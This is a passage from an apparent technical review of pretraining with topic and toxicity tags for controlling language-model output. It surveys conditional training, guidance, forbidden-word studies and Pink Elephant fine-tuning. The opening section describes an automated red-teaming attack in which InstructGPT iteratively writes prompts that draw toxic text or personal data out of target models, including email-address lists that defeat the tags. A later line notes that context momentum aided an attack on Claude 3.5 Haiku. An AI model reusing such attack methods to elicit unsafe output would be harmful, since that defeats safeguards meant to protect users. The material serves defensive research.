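Korbak and colleagues also tested the models against an automated attacker. They began with a pool of prompts likely to draw out bad text. The toxicity prompts came from the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts, and the team wrote the prompts for the other two tasks by hand. The target model answered each prompt 512 times, and the average score of its answers measured how well the prompt worked.

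The attacker was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions. In each round it received four prompts from the pool, with successful ones more likely to be chosen, and wrote 20 new prompts like them. The team ran ten rounds and repeated the procedure ten times for each model and task. During these attacks, the team put the "good" tag before the prompt, and the model under attack could not produce the "bad" tag in its answer.

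Conditional training held up well by comparison. After ten rounds, its average score on toxicity and personal data was up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. Filtering was similarly robust. Unlikelihood training was by far the most resistant to toxic prompts but the weakest of the five methods on personal data.

However, no method stopped the attacker. Under every objective, the average score kept rising from round to round and had not clearly leveled off after the tenth. We can therefore rank the models after ten rounds, but we cannot tell how badly they would do against an attacker who kept going.

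For toxicity, the most successful single prompt against the ordinary model produced answers with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the most successful one against the tagged model. For personal data, the tagged model had the higher score, at 0.058 compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model. In that task, the prompts that worked best on the tagged model were lists of made-up email addresses. Such a list makes another address a very likely continuation, whatever tag precedes it. A prompt listing symptoms and drug names might have the same effect on a model with topic tags.

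### Tagging from the start or only at the end

Training an existing model with tags takes much less compute than pretraining a new one. To measure how much control is lost this way, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of training and trained them on the remaining data with tags. On personal data, where a lower score is better, the model trained with tags from the start averaged 0.0013, the one with tags for the second half averaged 0.0018, and the one with tags for the last tenth averaged 0.0023.

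Attacks widened the difference between the fine-tuned model and the model tagged from the start. After only one round, the fine-tuned model scored as badly on personal data as the other model did after ten.

Late tagging also has a technical problem, because the model has to learn new tokens whose initial parameters are close to arbitrary. The team set each new tag's initial parameters to the average of those of all existing tokens, plus a little random noise, but control and general ability still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning.

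Models that were given tags only later in training were also trained on fewer tags overall, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of starting early from the effect of more tagged text. It also doesn't show how pretraining with tags compares with today's best fine-tuning. The team tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning but left it out because they could not get competitive results, and developers have since become far better at this kind of training.

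The experiment supports a narrower claim, that for steering by tag, a short tagged stage at the end of training works much less well than tags throughout. Gehman and colleagues likewise found that toxicity tags had little effect when added to an already trained GPT-2.

### Web addresses and topics as tags

Source and topic tags are closer to what a developer would need for medicine, but researchers have tested them mainly as a way to make training more efficient. Gao and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters on web text, putting the website's name before each document. At 1.6 billion parameters, their model averaged 56.7% on the ten sets of questions after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the tags cut the data needed by a third. The team had the resources for only one run of each setting, but estimated that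 repeated runs would vary little.

The tags still steered the model after the untagged final stage. Adding en.wikipedia.org to the start of the prompt made its output several times less toxic than that of an ordinary model without a tag, as measured by the classifier Korbak and colleagues had used. Without worked examples, the model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the tag named a trivia site and 53.6% when it named 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Even invented addresses could help, such as factquizmaster.com for general-knowledge questions.

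Gao and colleagues also ran a trial with topics in place of website names, which is more relevant to steering a model away from a topic. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters read each document and wrote a topic of two or three words, such as "technology leader biography". The model trained with these topics averaged 56.6%, practically the same as with website names. Writing the topics took about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly as much as training the model, so the team did not recommend it as a practical method.

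Replacing each website's name with a random string also gave 56.7%. The tags apparently helped training by showing which documents belonged together, and their wording made no difference. A developer can therefore use any token as the clean tag, since the model will learn its meaning from the text that follows it. But the topic trial measured only how many questions the model answered correctly, not whether a topic tag could keep the model on a subject or away from one.

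Fan and colleagues compared types of tag. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, with tags on 90% of the text. The tags were full web addresses, scores for educational quality, or topics and formats from WebOrganizer, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article". They also trained an ordinary model and a MeCo model on the same data. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests without tags, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with five.

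| Tags in training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| Quality score | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Topic and format | 46.3% | 46.7% |
| Web address and topic and format | 46.0% | 46.7% |
| MeCo | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Only web addresses sped up training. With five examples in the prompt, the model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Without examples, it had almost no advantage. Fan and colleagues relate this to experiments with artificial languages by Higuchi and colleagues (2025), in which tags helped only when the prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was. With a short prompt, a model has to guess the kind of text, and a model that usually had a tag in training may have had less practice at this.

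The MeCo model did no better than the ordinary one. Fan and colleagues suggest the two studies may disagree because they used different data, models and testing software. Both studies still found that web addresses can speed up training, but the failed replication is a reason not to count on a saving of a third.

Topic tags did not speed up training, but that is little evidence against using them for steering. A model can learn what health pages look like without getting better at general questions. The topic-tagged model's average score with five examples rose from 46.7% to 47.5% when the team supplied a tag that fitted the test, so it had learned to use the tags. It also followed them well when the team amplified their effect with guidance. For a developer who wants control, the useful finding is that topic tags did little or no harm to the model's general ability.

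### Broad and narrow topics

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025), a follow-up using the same model and data, found that topic labels can help if they are narrow. It compared WebOrganizer's combinations of topic and format with much narrower labels, which a Llama model wrote freely for each document. The broad labels again made no difference, with an average of 46.7% on five-example tests. The narrow labels raised the average to 47.3%, and the model trained with them did better after 80 billion tokens than the ordinary model did after 100 billion. This agrees with the trial by Gao and colleagues, whose topics were also narrow and free-form.

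Training efficiency and control therefore need different labels. Free-form labels have no fixed list, so medicine might appear as "knee surgery recovery", "tick bite advice" and thousands of other phrases. A clean tag covers everything except medicine, so it is probably too broad to make training faster.

Using both kinds of tag at once may not bring both benefits. When the team combined web addresses with narrow quality scores, the model learned faster at first but ended up no better than one without tags. In the earlier study, adding broad topic tags to web addresses removed the addresses' benefit. A developer who adds a clean tag to a corpus that already has web addresses should check whether the addresses still help.

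*Beyond URLs* also reports results from placing the tag after the document, so that the model had to predict it. With narrow topics, the average was again 47.3%. The model seems to benefit from having to work out what it has just read. But a tag at the end cannot steer the model, because the model has never seen text follow it. Such a tag could only help detect a topic after the model has written about it.

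### Tags in larger models

At least one large commercial model, Google's PaLM 2 (2023), used tags in pretraining. Google added control tokens for toxicity to part of the pretraining data, and Korbak and colleagues cite the model's good results as support for their approach. If tagging part of the corpus is enough, a developer could save money by running an expensive labeller on only a sample. But the tags in PaLM 2 were again for toxicity, and a rare topic might need a larger sample because the model has to see enough tagged examples of it.

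*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a different use of a tag in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025). The single tag marked potentially unsafe content. A program inserted it at random into harmful training text, with a 5% chance at each token, and left harmless text unchanged. The loss included the tag, so the model learned to predict it wherever a text turned harmful.

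A search method called SafeBeam uses the tag to detect unwanted text during generation, rather than to prompt the trained model. It keeps several unfinished continuations of a text and drops the ones that the model considers most likely to be followed by the tag. Applied to medicine, it would discard a draft as soon as the model began to expect a medical tag. This has an advantage over putting a clean tag at the start, because it responds to what the model is writing. But it relies on the model recognising medicine, so it would not work with a model that had never seen any medical text.

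Besides using the tag, Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful text to explain why it was harmful, and they turned the worst examples into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request.

### When to start

Sam and colleagues reused these safety measures and varied when in training they began. They trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model had the measures from the start. Two others were first trained only on safe text, and the measures began after 20% of the tokens for one and 60% for the other. The fourth was trained only on safe text throughout. They then gave the models harmful requests and counted how often the models complied.

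The best time to start depended on how the models generated text. With SafeBeam, starting early worked best, whether the models were tested straight after pretraining or after fine-tuning for conversation. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% was usually safest. Before any fine-tuning, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe of the four.

The team also fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training. SafeBeam again did best when the measures began at the start of training, while ordinary sampling did best when they began around 20% of the way through. However, SafeBeam worked better with the later starts against attacks that automatically search for a string of characters to make a model comply.

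Early tags also affected the models' activations. The team trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe text using these activations, and it was most accurate when the tags had been there from the beginning. This fits the results with SafeBeam, which depends on the model reliably recognising unsafe text. Starting early did not obviously reduce general ability. The average score on standard tests was 37.2% with the measures from the start and 36.1% with safe text only.

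The good results for a later start need not conflict with those of Korbak and colleagues, because the late-starting models in the two studies had first been trained on different text. Korbak's models had already seen toxic text and personal data without tags, and then had to relearn when to produce them. Sam's models had seen only safe text before the measures began, so they first saw harmful text together with the tags, rewritten explanations and refusals. The equivalent of Sam's approach for medicine would be to filter out medical text for the first fifth of training and then add it with tags.

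No experiment here shows whether that would help. Sam and colleagues compared the full set of measures with a version that had rewriting and refusals but no tags, and they did not test tags alone. The models that started earlier also saw more rewritten text and more refusals. A developer who plans to steer with a clean tag has better reason to follow Korbak's result, which concerns tags alone, and start tagging at the beginning of training.

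## Generating text that stays off the topic

Suppose a trained model has learned a clean tag and a medical tag. A user types "The doctor looked at the rash and", and the developer wants the text to continue without a diagnosis. The developer can start the text with the clean tag, stop the model from producing the medical tag, or ask for a permitted topic. The developer can also use guidance, which compares the next-token scores with and without a tag and shifts the scores by the difference. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, and a developer can combine them.

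### Starting clean and blocking the medical tag

Under the clean tag, the model predicts each token as if the labeller had found no medicine in the text. This works better than banning words, because few words are medical on their own. For example, "The doctor put her on" may continue with "an antibiotic" or "the guest list".

Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, write out what exact control would require. Let $A$ mean that the finished text has the wanted property, here that it contains no medicine. The probability of the next token should then be

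$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, A) = p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\frac{p(A \mid x_{\le t})}{p(A \mid x_{<t})}$$

The fraction compares the chance of a clean ending after adding the token with the chance before adding it. Calculating it directly would mean checking far too many possible continuations. A clean tag provides an estimate without this search. In training, the tag preceded whole segments, so the model learned which openings tend to lead to clean segments.

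The estimate covers only the segment that follows the tag. After that segment, a model that predicts its own tags may generate the medical tag. To block that tag, a program sets the tag's score to minus infinity at every step. This reduces the tag's probability to zero and redistributes it among the remaining tokens.

Even with the medical tag blocked, the model can occasionally write a medical sentence with no tag. Suppose 1% of sentences in training had no tag, and the context makes the next sentence 70% likely to be medical. The model then gives the medical tag a probability of about 69%, the clean tag 30% and an untagged sentence 1%. Blocking the medical tag raises the chance of an untagged sentence to about 3%. Since 70% of those would be medical, about 2% of the sentences at this point would still be medical. A program can prevent untagged sentences by inserting the clean tag at the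 start of every sentence. Models like those of Fan and colleagues need this anyway, because they never learned to produce tags.

A developer who doesn't trust the clean tag can also check the text with a classifier. A program might generate several drafts and keep the one with the best score. Ahmed and colleagues estimate the fraction in the formula while the model is writing. For each likely next token, their program generates one continuation, scores it with a classifier, and uses that score to estimate how similar continuations would score.

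Ahmed and colleagues tested this on toxicity with a small Llama model and 400 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. With ordinary sampling, the model wrote something toxic at least once in ten attempts for 37% of the prompts. Keeping the best of several drafts reduced this to 2.75%, and the new method reduced it to 0.25%. They used the same classifier to steer the text and to grade it, so the true rates may be higher. They also tested steering text towards topics, but not away from them.

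### Asking for a permitted topic

If the training data had a tag for every topic, the developer can ask for text about travel or cooking. This suits a product with one subject, such as a recipe assistant. But as with the cooking code, some medical content can still appear. Fan and colleagues gave a model the words "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" and steered it towards fashion and beauty, in the style of a personal blog. The generated text attributed the assassination to Caesar's taste in makeup. It then added, twice, that makeup had medicinal purposes, and that the Romans believed it could heal infections.

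That is a single sample from a small model. A larger one would probably write better history, but fashion blogs do discuss skin complaints.

### Guidance

The Caesar example used guidance. Write $s(x \mid c)$ for the score, or logit, that the model gives token $x$ under tag $c$, and $s(x \mid \varnothing)$ for its score without a tag. A program turns these scores into probabilities only after combining them. The formula that Fan and colleagues used is

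$$\hat{s}(x) = s(x \mid \varnothing) + \gamma\,\big[s(x \mid c) - s(x \mid \varnothing)\big]$$

The strength $\gamma$ sets how much of the tag's effect to apply. At 0 the tag has no effect, at 1 it has its ordinary effect, and above 1 the formula exaggerates it. The model has to run twice for every token, once with the tag and once without, which nearly doubles the computation needed to generate text.

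Fan and colleagues tested this with 50 prompts on health and 50 on history. Their models continued each prompt for 64 tokens, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the results from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The tag contained the matching topic and the format "Knowledge Article", and the guidance strength was 1.5. The table shows the average grades.

| Prompts | Model | No tag | Tag | Tag with guidance |
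|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Trained with topic tags | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 |
| Health | Trained without tags | 7.75 | 7.79 | 7.66 |
| History | Trained with topic tags | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 |
| History | Trained without tags | 5.19 | 5.95 | 6.04 |

The tag alone made little difference to the tagged model, but guidance raised its grade by about one point on health and almost two on history. The model trained without tags gained nothing from guidance on health, so the improvement there depended on training with tags.

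This experiment steered towards a topic, and the grades measured the quality of the text rather than how much of it was about health. Fan and colleagues give only one example of steering away from a topic, using the Caesar prompt, the fashion tag and a strength of −2. The model wrote about Roman politics, but it also did so at strength 0, so the example can't show whether the steering had any effect.

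### Reversing the sign

The idea of steering away comes from image generators, whose users can list things they don't want to see in a "negative prompt". Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to language models. Their formula starts from the probabilities under the negative prompt $\bar{c}$ and moves towards those under the wanted prompt $c$:

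$$\log \hat{p}(x) = \log p(x \mid \bar{c}) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x \mid \bar{c})\big]$$

To steer away from medicine, let $\bar{c}$ be the medical tag, let $c$ be no tag at all, and write the strength as $\gamma = 1 + \lambda$. Collecting the terms gives

$$\log \hat{p}(x) = \log p(x \mid \varnothing) - \lambda\,\big[\log p(x \mid \text{medical}) - \log p(x \mid \varnothing)\big]$$

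up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula of Fan and colleagues with a strength of $-\lambda$. The program works out what the medical tag would add to each token's score and subtracts $\lambda$ times that amount.

Suppose there are only two outcomes, a medical word or some other word, and the medical word has a probability of 0.10 without the tag and 0.40 with it. Its odds are 1 to 9 (0.10/0.90) without the tag and 2 to 3 (0.40/0.60) with it, so the tag multiplies the odds by 6. Subtracting the full difference divides the odds by 6, and subtracting half of it divides them by the square root of 6, about 2.45.

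| Share of the difference subtracted ($\lambda$) | Odds of the medical word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| Half (0.5) | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| All (1) | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Twice (2) | 0.003 | 0.003 |

A word's probability never reaches zero, however strong the guidance. If the medical tag doesn't change a word's probability, subtracting the tag's effect does nothing, so guidance is limited by what the model learned about the tag.

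### What too much strength does

A strong push also suppresses permitted words that often appear near the topic. By Bayes' rule, the medical tag scales a word's probability in proportion to the chance that a passage containing the word is medical. Subtracting the tag's effect therefore divides the word's probability by that chance to the power $\lambda$. A perfect clean tag would instead multiply the word's probability by the chance that the passage is *not* medical.

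The two calculations give very different results for "ticks". In the table, three words start out equally likely, and the last four columns show how likely each is compared with "cake" after steering. The chances in the second column are invented.

| Word | Chance that the passage is medical | Perfect clean tag | Clean tag at strength 2 | Half the medical tag subtracted | All of it subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
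| cake | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ticks | 20% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| doxycycline | 95% | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Subtracting the whole effect of the medical tag makes "ticks" twenty times less likely than "cake", although four in five passages about ticks are not medical. Amplifying the clean tag instead suppresses "doxycycline" more and "ticks" much less. It is therefore the better first choice for a developer who wants the model to keep writing about biology, but its advantage shrinks if the labeller missed a lot of medical text.

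Researchers have run into the same problem with image generators. One remedy adjusts the push at each step according to how likely the unwanted content is. But tuning this remedy for a stronger effect tends to degrade harmless content, according to *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026). *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) aims for the exact distribution of images without the unwanted content, which corresponds to the perfect clean tag in the table. It uses a small classifier and repeated resampling, and reports a better balance between avoidance and quality.

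Setting the strength too high can also produce nonsense. Suppose a stray word fragment has a probability of 1 in 10,000 without the medical tag and 1 in 1,000,000 with it. Subtracting the full difference multiplies its weight by 100, and subtracting twice the difference multiplies it by 10,000. A vocabulary contains many such fragments, and the model's estimates for rare tokens are not very reliable. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds a threshold so that the program avoids any token that is very unlikely under the normal prompt, whatever guidance does to its score.

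Strong guidance towards a prompt can lower the quality of a model's output. Sanchez and colleagues had a model with 350 million parameters write short programs. It solved 11.0% of the problems without guidance, 11.8% at a guidance strength of 1.1 and 8.6% at a strength of 2. With 100 attempts at each problem, its success rate fell from 22.0% without guidance to 17.6% at a strength of 2, because guidance made the attempts less varied.

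People tolerated strong guidance better in chat. Sanchez and colleagues used a chatbot's default instruction as the negative prompt and an edited version, such as one asking for a sad reply, as the wanted prompt. At strength 3, raters judged that the guided reply followed the edited instruction better 75% of the time, and they found it no less relevant to the user's question. Relevance fell at strengths of 4 and above. The best strength varied a lot with the task.

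*Commitment Before Realization* (2026) measured fluency directly, in models that fill in a text's tokens in any order rather than from left to right. It used perplexity, which is higher when a separate language model assigns a text a lower probability. A little guidance made the text more fluent, but at the highest strength perplexity was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum. None of these tests pushed a model away from a topic, so a developer steering away from medicine would have to find the limit on guidance strength again.

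### Why "anything but medicine" is hard to ask for

Health pages share vocabulary and concerns, so a health tag steers the model towards a specific kind of text. Clean pages, such as recipes, tax advice and football reports, have only the absence of medicine in common. When a prompt has nothing to do with medicine, the clean tag hardly changes the model's predictions. If the next sentence has a 2% chance of being medical, ruling that out multiplies the probability of each alternative by only about 1.02.

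The clean tag has to change the model's predictions much more after "The doctor looked at the rash and". If 70% of continuations are medical, the rest must become more than three times as likely. The model also has few examples to learn from, because few clean pages contain such an opening. It might have the doctor admire the wallpaper, but the tag doesn't point to that or any other specific continuation.

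A written request also puts the word "medicine" into the context, which was the problem with the OpenHermes models. Rana (2026) studied this in *Semantic Gravity Wells* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and 2,500 questions that have an obvious one-word answer. Rana told the model not to use that word, for example by asking it to name the capital of France without using "Paris".

The model used the word more often when the word was already likely without the instruction. The word appeared in 5% of answers when its probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%. Naming the word sometimes raised its probability, which happened in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. In 40% of the failures, the instruction lowered the probability, but not by enough. Rana therefore attributes most failures to weak suppression rather than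 to the mention of the word.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), another study of forbidden words, suggests that asking a model to "focus on Y instead of X" may be more robust than a prohibition, but leaves this for future research. Tags also avoid the difficulty with prohibitions. A clean tag need not mention medicine. With guidance, the medical tag appears only in a second run of the model, which the program uses for comparison, so the tag never enters the text that the model is continuing.

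### The Pink Elephant problem

In early 2024, *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* described fine-tuning a model to follow written instructions to avoid a subject. The team called the forbidden subject the Pink Elephant and a permitted alternative the Grey Elephant. In one example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities must not bring up American ones. The developer names the forbidden subject in the prompt, so one model can serve many products.

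The training data consisted of 162,000 conversations in 29 areas, including sport, health and politics. The team built it in four steps.

1. GPT-4 proposed everyday topics and about 2,500 pairs of rival subjects, such as Nike and Adidas. The team checked them by hand.
2. An open model with 70 billion parameters planned and wrote conversations in which the chatbot ended up mentioning the forbidden subject.
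3. The same model criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden subject.
4. Filters removed conversations in which the subject came up too early, was missing from the original reply or survived the rewriting.

Each conversation then had a bad original reply and a better revision. The team fine-tuned the OpenHermes chat models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one and keeps the model close to its starting point. Using these pairs avoided the usual step of having people or a model rank several replies.

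For the test, the models wrote the last reply in new conversations about pairs of subjects that were not in the training data. The table shows how often they mentioned the forbidden subject.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B, fine-tuned | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, fine-tuned | 34% | 15% |
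| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Fine-tuning roughly halved how often two small models mentioned subjects they had been told to avoid, bringing them close to GPT-4. Without the instruction, they mentioned those subjects as often as before, so they had not simply learned to avoid them. Their scores on general tests barely changed. GPT-4 judged the replies, including its own, but two of the researchers checked 200 of them without knowing which model had written each one. One agreed with GPT-4 on 98.5% of them and the other on 94.5%.

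The team also tried guidance towards the instruction at a strength of 1.5, which made almost no difference to any of the OpenHermes models. The instruction had little effect on the original models, so guidance had little to amplify. But the fine-tuned models did respond to the instruction, so this doesn't explain why guidance failed to help them too. Good results with topic tags may therefore not carry over to written instructions.

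Even the best model in the test mentioned the forbidden subject in about one conversation in eight, though the team had designed the conversations to lead to it. Most of the forbidden subjects were single things, such as a company or a sport. The team left open whether the training would work for a whole category, or for two forbidden subjects at once. A model told to avoid medicine has to recognise thousands of things that the instruction doesn't name.

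### Forbidding words in a game of Taboo

A more recent paper, *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), compares prohibitions applied through the prompt, the choice of tokens, and the model's activations. It had two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, play Taboo with 194 Italian cards. In Taboo, a player describes a word without using the forbidden words on a card. The experiment ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without the reasoning it writes before an answer.

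The prompt listed the forbidden words, with an instruction to avoid them and any words with the same root. Two methods of controlling the choice of tokens were also tried. One blocked every token that might belong to a forbidden word before the model began writing. The other let the model finish each word, compared its root with the roots of the forbidden words, and went back to try again if it matched one.

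Candussio and colleagues changed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Rathi and Radford used for labelling. They found the feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word, and pushed the activations away from the average direction of those features at every step. The prompt in this version did not mention the forbidden words.

The table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules of the game.

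| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Words checked during writing | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Activations changed | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

When the prompt did not include the forbidden words, 34.0% of Gemma's descriptions still followed the rules. Naming the words in the prompt therefore helped far more than it hurt. Reasoning also greatly affected how well gpt-oss-20b followed the prompt. Blocking tokens did not reach 100% mainly because the models sometimes used the word they were supposed to describe. Taboo forbids this, but the prompt did not include that rule. Changing the activations was much less reliable than the other methods.

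The method also affected how well people could guess the words from the descriptions. In a small test, eight people guessed correctly from 38% of the descriptions written under token or word blocking, 31% of those written with changed activations and 23% of those written from the prompt alone. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking pushes a model towards precise paraphrases, while an instruction makes it overcautious and vague. A developer who wants a model to avoid medicine would not want precise paraphrases, because they express the same ideas in other words.

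Blocking tokens in advance can also remove too much. One card's forbidden list included the Italian exclamation *per la miseria*. The program treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as separate forbidden words, and blocked 2,171 tokens that shared a beginning with part of the phrase. On average, it blocked 469 tokens per card, though each card had only a handful of forbidden words. A list long enough to cover medicine would block many more, including pieces of ordinary words unrelated to medicine. Blocking a medical tag removes only one token, so the model can still write about a doctor at a party.

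## When the surrounding text overrides the tag

The model predicts the next token from both the clean tag and the surrounding text. When the tag comes before "The doctor looked at the rash and", the tag makes a medical continuation less likely, but the words after it make one more likely. Enough medical text can cancel most of the tag's effect.

The same conflict occurs in large chat models. Castillo and colleagues discuss "context momentum", in which the most likely next token differs from the one the developer wants. They cite research that found that this was a major factor in a successful attack on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

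### How the tag and the context combine

The formula for a corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit pages extends to any number of sources or topics. Write $z$ for the topic, which the model cannot see directly. Castillo and colleagues give the general form:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_z p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)\; p(z \mid x_{<t})$$

The term $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$ is the probability of the next token if the topic is $z$. The term $p(z \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the topic is $z$, given the context. It corresponds to the earlier weight $q$.

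If the model receives $z$ as an input, it no longer has to estimate the topic, and $p(z \mid x_{<t})$ drops out of the formula. The person who writes the prompt then loses control over the topic. But this holds only if the input is always correct, and a clean tag is the verdict of a labeller that misses some text. With a tag $c$, the formula becomes

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) = \sum_z p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)\; p(z \mid x_{<t}, c)$$

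assuming that the tag adds nothing once the topic is known. The clean tag lowers the weight on medicine, and medical text in the context raises it again.

### How many medical sentences a clean tag can withstand

In the earlier example of a million-document corpus with medicine as the unwanted topic, the labeller missed 200 medical documents at the middle threshold. The odds that a clean-tagged document is medical are therefore 200 to 980,100, or about 0.0002.

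Suppose a medical sentence is ten times as likely to appear in a medical document as in any other. By Bayes' rule, each medical sentence in the context multiplies the odds that the document is medical by 10. The odds are about 0.2 after three sentences (a probability of 17%) and about 2 after four (67%). The table gives this probability for each of the three thresholds and for a model without tags.

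| Medical sentences in the context | No tag | Clean tag, high threshold (90% recall) | Clean tag, middle threshold (98% recall) | Clean tag, low threshold (99.5% recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 91% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 4 | 99% | 91% | 67% | 35% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 84% |

In general, with $\pi$, $r$ and $f$ again standing for the share of medical documents, the recall and the rate of false flags, and $k$ for the factor that each of $n$ medical sentences contributes,

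$$\text{odds} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-r}{1-f}\times k^{\,n}$$

The middle fraction is the effect of the clean tag. It divides the odds by about 10 at the high threshold, which one medical sentence cancels, and by about 50 at the middle threshold, which takes 1.7 sentences to cancel. For the tag to withstand one more sentence, the developer has to cut the amount of missed text to a tenth of its current level.

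The factor of 10 is invented, and real sentences are not independent, so a second sentence about the same rash is weaker evidence than the first. Labelling errors aren't random either. A labeller would rarely miss a document that opens with four plainly medical sentences, so the medical documents tagged clean are mostly less obvious. The table therefore probably overstates the effect of a plainly medical prompt. The calculation would be more accurate for a prompt about an uncle's "fight with the big C", because a labeller is more likely to miss that sort of text.

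### If the labels were perfect

A perfect labeller would leave no medical documents under the clean tag. The odds of a medical document would then start at zero and stay at zero however many times they were multiplied by 10, so an ideal predictor would never return to medicine, whatever the prompt.

A real model may behave differently, because it would never have seen a clean tag followed by medical text, so training would not have penalised any prediction it made there. It might follow the tag, or it might continue with medicine because medical sentences usually follow one another elsewhere in the corpus. Nobody seems to have tested topic tags in this situation. In the closest evidence, from Korbak and colleagues, an attacker kept making progress against a very strict "good" tag.

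### A new tag for every sentence

Tagging every sentence supplies some of the missing examples. On the page about the walk, the sentence about the café has a clean tag and directly follows the one about the doctor and the doxycycline. From many such pages, the model can learn that a medical passage may end at a clean tag. This may be one reason Korbak and colleagues got better results from tagging sentences than from tagging whole documents.

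Tagging every sentence makes the tag harder to override. A single tag at the top of a document divides the odds of medical text only once, while every further medical sentence multiplies them, but a tag on each sentence divides them every time. If the context makes the next sentence 70% likely to be medical, and the labeller has the same error rates on sentences as it had on documents at the middle threshold, a clean tag reduces the probability to about 4.5%. A probability of 99% falls only to 67%, so a very one-sided context can still override the tag.

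Each clean sentence the model writes also makes the context less medical, so the next tag works better. However, a labeller that misses a euphemism in one sentence will probably miss it in the next, so repeated tags help less with euphemistic text.

The developer also has to decide how to tag the user's prompt. A clean tag in front of a prompt full of symptoms is a combination that was rare in training. A program could instead run the labeller over the prompt, tag its medical sentences as medical, and switch to the clean tag where the model starts writing. The resulting text would look much more like the training data. Korbak and colleagues put the "good" tag before the prompt in their attacks, so their results don't show how well this alternative would work.

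### Tags can make short prompts harder to interpret

A model that usually has a tag gets less practice at working out the topic from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* using artificial languages, where the experimenter knows the hidden category of every text.

Each text started as a single symbol, which five rounds of rules expanded into a long string. In each round, the program picked one of two sets of rules at random, so there were 32 possible grammars. Depending on the version, the tags showed which set it had picked in none of the rounds, the first, the first three or all five. In the tagged versions, half of the training texts had these tags and the other half had blank tokens in their place. The models were 12-layer transformers.

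Higuchi and colleagues then tested each model without tags. They gave it the beginning of a string and checked whether it completed the string according to the rules. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Rounds revealed by tags in training | Prompt of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
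| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given five tokens, the model trained with full tags never produced a valid string, while the model trained without tags produced one four times out of five. Given 25 tokens, all the tagged models did slightly better than the untagged one. The tags made it easier to learn each grammar but harder to tell from a few tokens which grammar was in use.

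A second test supported this explanation. Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the choice of rules from the models' activations. After a prompt of five tokens, the classifiers for models with three or five tags did little better than chance. By 50 or 100 tokens, they had closed most of the gap with the untagged model. All the models had almost the same average next-token loss when run without tags, so a developer who monitored only the loss would not have noticed the problem.

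In the mixture formula, the tagged texts teach the model $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$, and only the untagged texts require it to learn $p(z \mid x_{<t})$. A tag that is either "clean" or "medical" is most like the version with one round revealed, which did about as well as the untagged model on five-token prompts. The damage appeared with more detailed tags, so narrow labels such as "tick bite advice" may be more of a concern.

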